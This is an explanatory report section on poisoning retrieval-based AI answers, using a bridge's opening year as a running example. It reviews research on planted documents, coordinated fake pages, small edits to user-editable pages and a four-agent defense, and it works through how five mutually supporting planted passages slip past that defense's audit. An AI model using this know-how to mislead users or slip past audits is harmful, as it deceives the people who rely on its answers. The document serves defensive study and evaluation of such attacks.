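Repetition is another reason to weigh sources outside the model. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) cites a finding that models prefer information from institutions but that repetition by less credible sources can reverse this preference. An attacker who can't imitate the archive may therefore succeed by repeating the false year on many other sites.

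A second source corroborates an answer far better when its information has a separate origin. Suppose two publishers each give the wrong opening year for 2% of bridges. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong for only 0.04% of bridges, and they will give the same wrong year even less often. If one copies the other, both will be wrong for 2%, so the second source adds nothing.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) presents an attack in which one planted document names several supposedly independent authorities. Before counting two named authorities as separate sources for an answer such as 1947, the system or the user therefore has to find both originals and check that neither depends on the other.

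### Cordon-MAS: separating the reader from the writer

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) keep raw documents away from the model that writes the answer. They argue that a model may detect a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. In one test, a model told to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information still endorsed the attacker's claim on 24% of questions.

Cordon-MAS divides the work among four agents:

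1. The extractor reads the documents and turns them into short claims, such as "Halden Street Bridge, opened in, 1931", each with its source.
2. The auditor compares the claims and removes those that look risky.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesizer writes an answer using only the approved claims.

The extractor removes persuasive wording, including most of what a planted passage might use to present itself as authoritative. The auditor then scores each claim as

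R = I × (1 − S),

where I measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims with R above 0.65.

For simplicity, we assume that every claim about the opening year has an influence of 0.9, and we ignore passages that give no date. If four honest passages give 1931 and one planted passage gives 1947, no other passage supports 1947, so its score is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. Each 1931 claim has support from three of the other four passages, so its score is about 0.23.

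If the attacker plants five passages instead, four of the other eight passages support each 1947 claim, so the claim's score falls to 0.45 and the auditor accepts it. The rule can also reject the correct year, 1931. If only one passage gives that year and no other passage supports it, the score is 0.9 and the system refuses to answer.

Across five datasets, Cordon-MAS lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. It also refused 40% of clean questions, those asked with no planted documents, but the undefended system gave wrong answers to many of these. Across all clean questions, Cordon-MAS reduced correct answers from about 53% to about 49% and wrong answers from 47% to about 11%. It did worst on HotpotQA, where it answered only 40% of clean questions, because the extractor reads each document separately and can miss facts that depend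 on two documents.

Yu and colleagues also tested attacks designed against Cordon-MAS. Planted documents that supported each other passed the audit 70.3% of the time and got through the whole pipeline 63.3% of the time. An attack using five documents presented as corrections had an attack success rate (ASR) of 26% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Even in the ordinary tests, the ASR on SciFact was 2% in the main test but 26.5% in a larger sample of 100 questions.

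The separation therefore limits the effect of persuasive text, but the audit still depends on agreement among the documents in the collection. Yu and colleagues conclude that stopping coordinated documents requires outside evidence, such as the publisher's identity or a verified database.

### When to refuse, and when to check

Refusing to answer is useful only if the system still answers when it has good evidence. Yingyan He's tests included a check that compared each answer with its cited evidence. Defenses with this check kept the attack success rate low by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions, but they also lowered clean accuracy by up to 74 percentage points. In the main tests, the check marked answers as unconfirmed but never identified a contradiction.

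An attacker may also want the system to refuse to answer, for example to hide a product recall. Operators should therefore record refusals separately from correct answers and give users another way to reach the source.

How much checking an answer needs depends on what someone will do with it. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a reliable check, the check is worthwhile when

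p × L > c, or p > c/L.

Suppose a wrong opening year would cost $50 in reprinted leaflets, and checking it costs $5. The check is worthwhile if the answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If an engineer uses the year to estimate the strength of the steel, an error might cost $1 million. Even a $50 check is then worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds 0.005%, and a test on 100 questions can't show that a system's error rate is that low.

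The same reasoning applies to limits on an automated agent. The agent could enter the year in a draft that a person will review, but it shouldn't rely on a retrieved passage to close the bridge, approve a load limit or send a payment. These limits reduce L, though they don't make the answer more reliable.

### A curated internal collection

An operator has the most control over a curated collection, so the natural first defense is to restrict which documents enter it. Yingyan He tested a register of approved documents, which blocked every passage from an unlisted document. The register caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy in the main configuration, but a variant with a different graph setting lost 32 percentage points.

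The register had a gap because the system also built a graph of facts and descriptions from its documents, and the descriptions didn't record their sources. When He left a genuine amendment off the register, its wording still reached the model for 14 of the 16 questions that could be measured. Planted text reached the model the same way. An operator should therefore apply the register before indexing, so that unapproved text never enters a graph, summary or stored answer.

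Controlling which documents are admitted doesn't fix outdated or mistaken ones, or stop an employee with access from changing a number. The building-regulations system repeated fake amendment notices in all 18 test answers, often alongside the correct value, so a test that checked only values would have missed the notices.

Before relying on an answer from a curated collection, someone should check that:

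- the cited document is on the register and has an identifiable owner
- nobody has changed the document since its approval
- the document is the current edition and applies to the case
- the passage actually supports the answer, which a person should confirm for any safety-critical value

For the bridge, the official opening record should count for more than a slide deck in the same company folder, even though both are internal documents.

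### A collection many people can edit

An attacker can influence AI systems' answers without creating a new page by adding a sentence to one the systems already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report. They simulated adding about 13 words to one frequently retrieved page, without changing the live web. When an agent retrieved the edited page, its report mentioned the attacker's invented product or business 38–51% of the time. Across all runs, the rate was 22–37%.

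Filtering the text worked poorly. The planted snippets were slightly more fluent than ordinary user comments, so a filter that removes text with high perplexity would mostly remove the wrong snippets. Blocking eight user-content sites stopped the attack on those sites and lowered an automatic quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But the score may not measure what users lose when an agent ignores firsthand experience, and a fixed blocklist misses other sites that anyone can edit.

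Someone who gets 1947 from an editable page should check the page's history to see when the year was added, who added it and what source they gave, then open that source and look for a second one with a separate origin. A claim that has survived for years deserves somewhat more trust, but it could still be false. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recall an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade.

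If the history is unavailable or doesn't help verify the claim, the system should report the claim as unconfirmed. An operator can also hold new edits until a trusted editor reviews them, though this delays corrections.

### Open web search

On the open web, an operator can't control who publishes, and an attacker can create many pages that appear to confirm each other. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and generated more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. An invented product is easy to promote this way because no honest pages contradict the false ones.

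The method also works on medical claims. In an interview in CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), a researcher at the security company Lasso describes using ordinary web-writing techniques, without hidden instructions, to place a false medical claim in AI answers. This succeeded up to 98% of the time in some cases.

General safety filters offer little protection. Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, tested three of them on web pages rewritten to spread false information through AI search. The best filter reduced the attack success rate by 5.7% of its original value. A filter built for this kind of attack reduced it by 47.6%, so just over half of the attacks that had worked still succeeded.

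How far to rely on an answer also depends on which search product produced it. In Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's sample, user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Systems can read pages they don't cite, so the difference is only a rough guide to exposure. Avoiding user-written pages doesn't guarantee good sources either. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that, for most models, citations to unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common on subjects that can affect people's health or finances.

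Before relying on a web answer, the user should identify who published each cited page and whether that publisher is in a position to know. If several pages give 1947 for the bridge, the user should trace them back until they reach separate records or a single origin. This means finding the city archive through its known address instead of a link in the answer, then looking for a newspaper from the time. For a medicine, an investment or a legal deadline, the user should go first to the responsible authority's site and use the AI answer only as a guide to what to look up.
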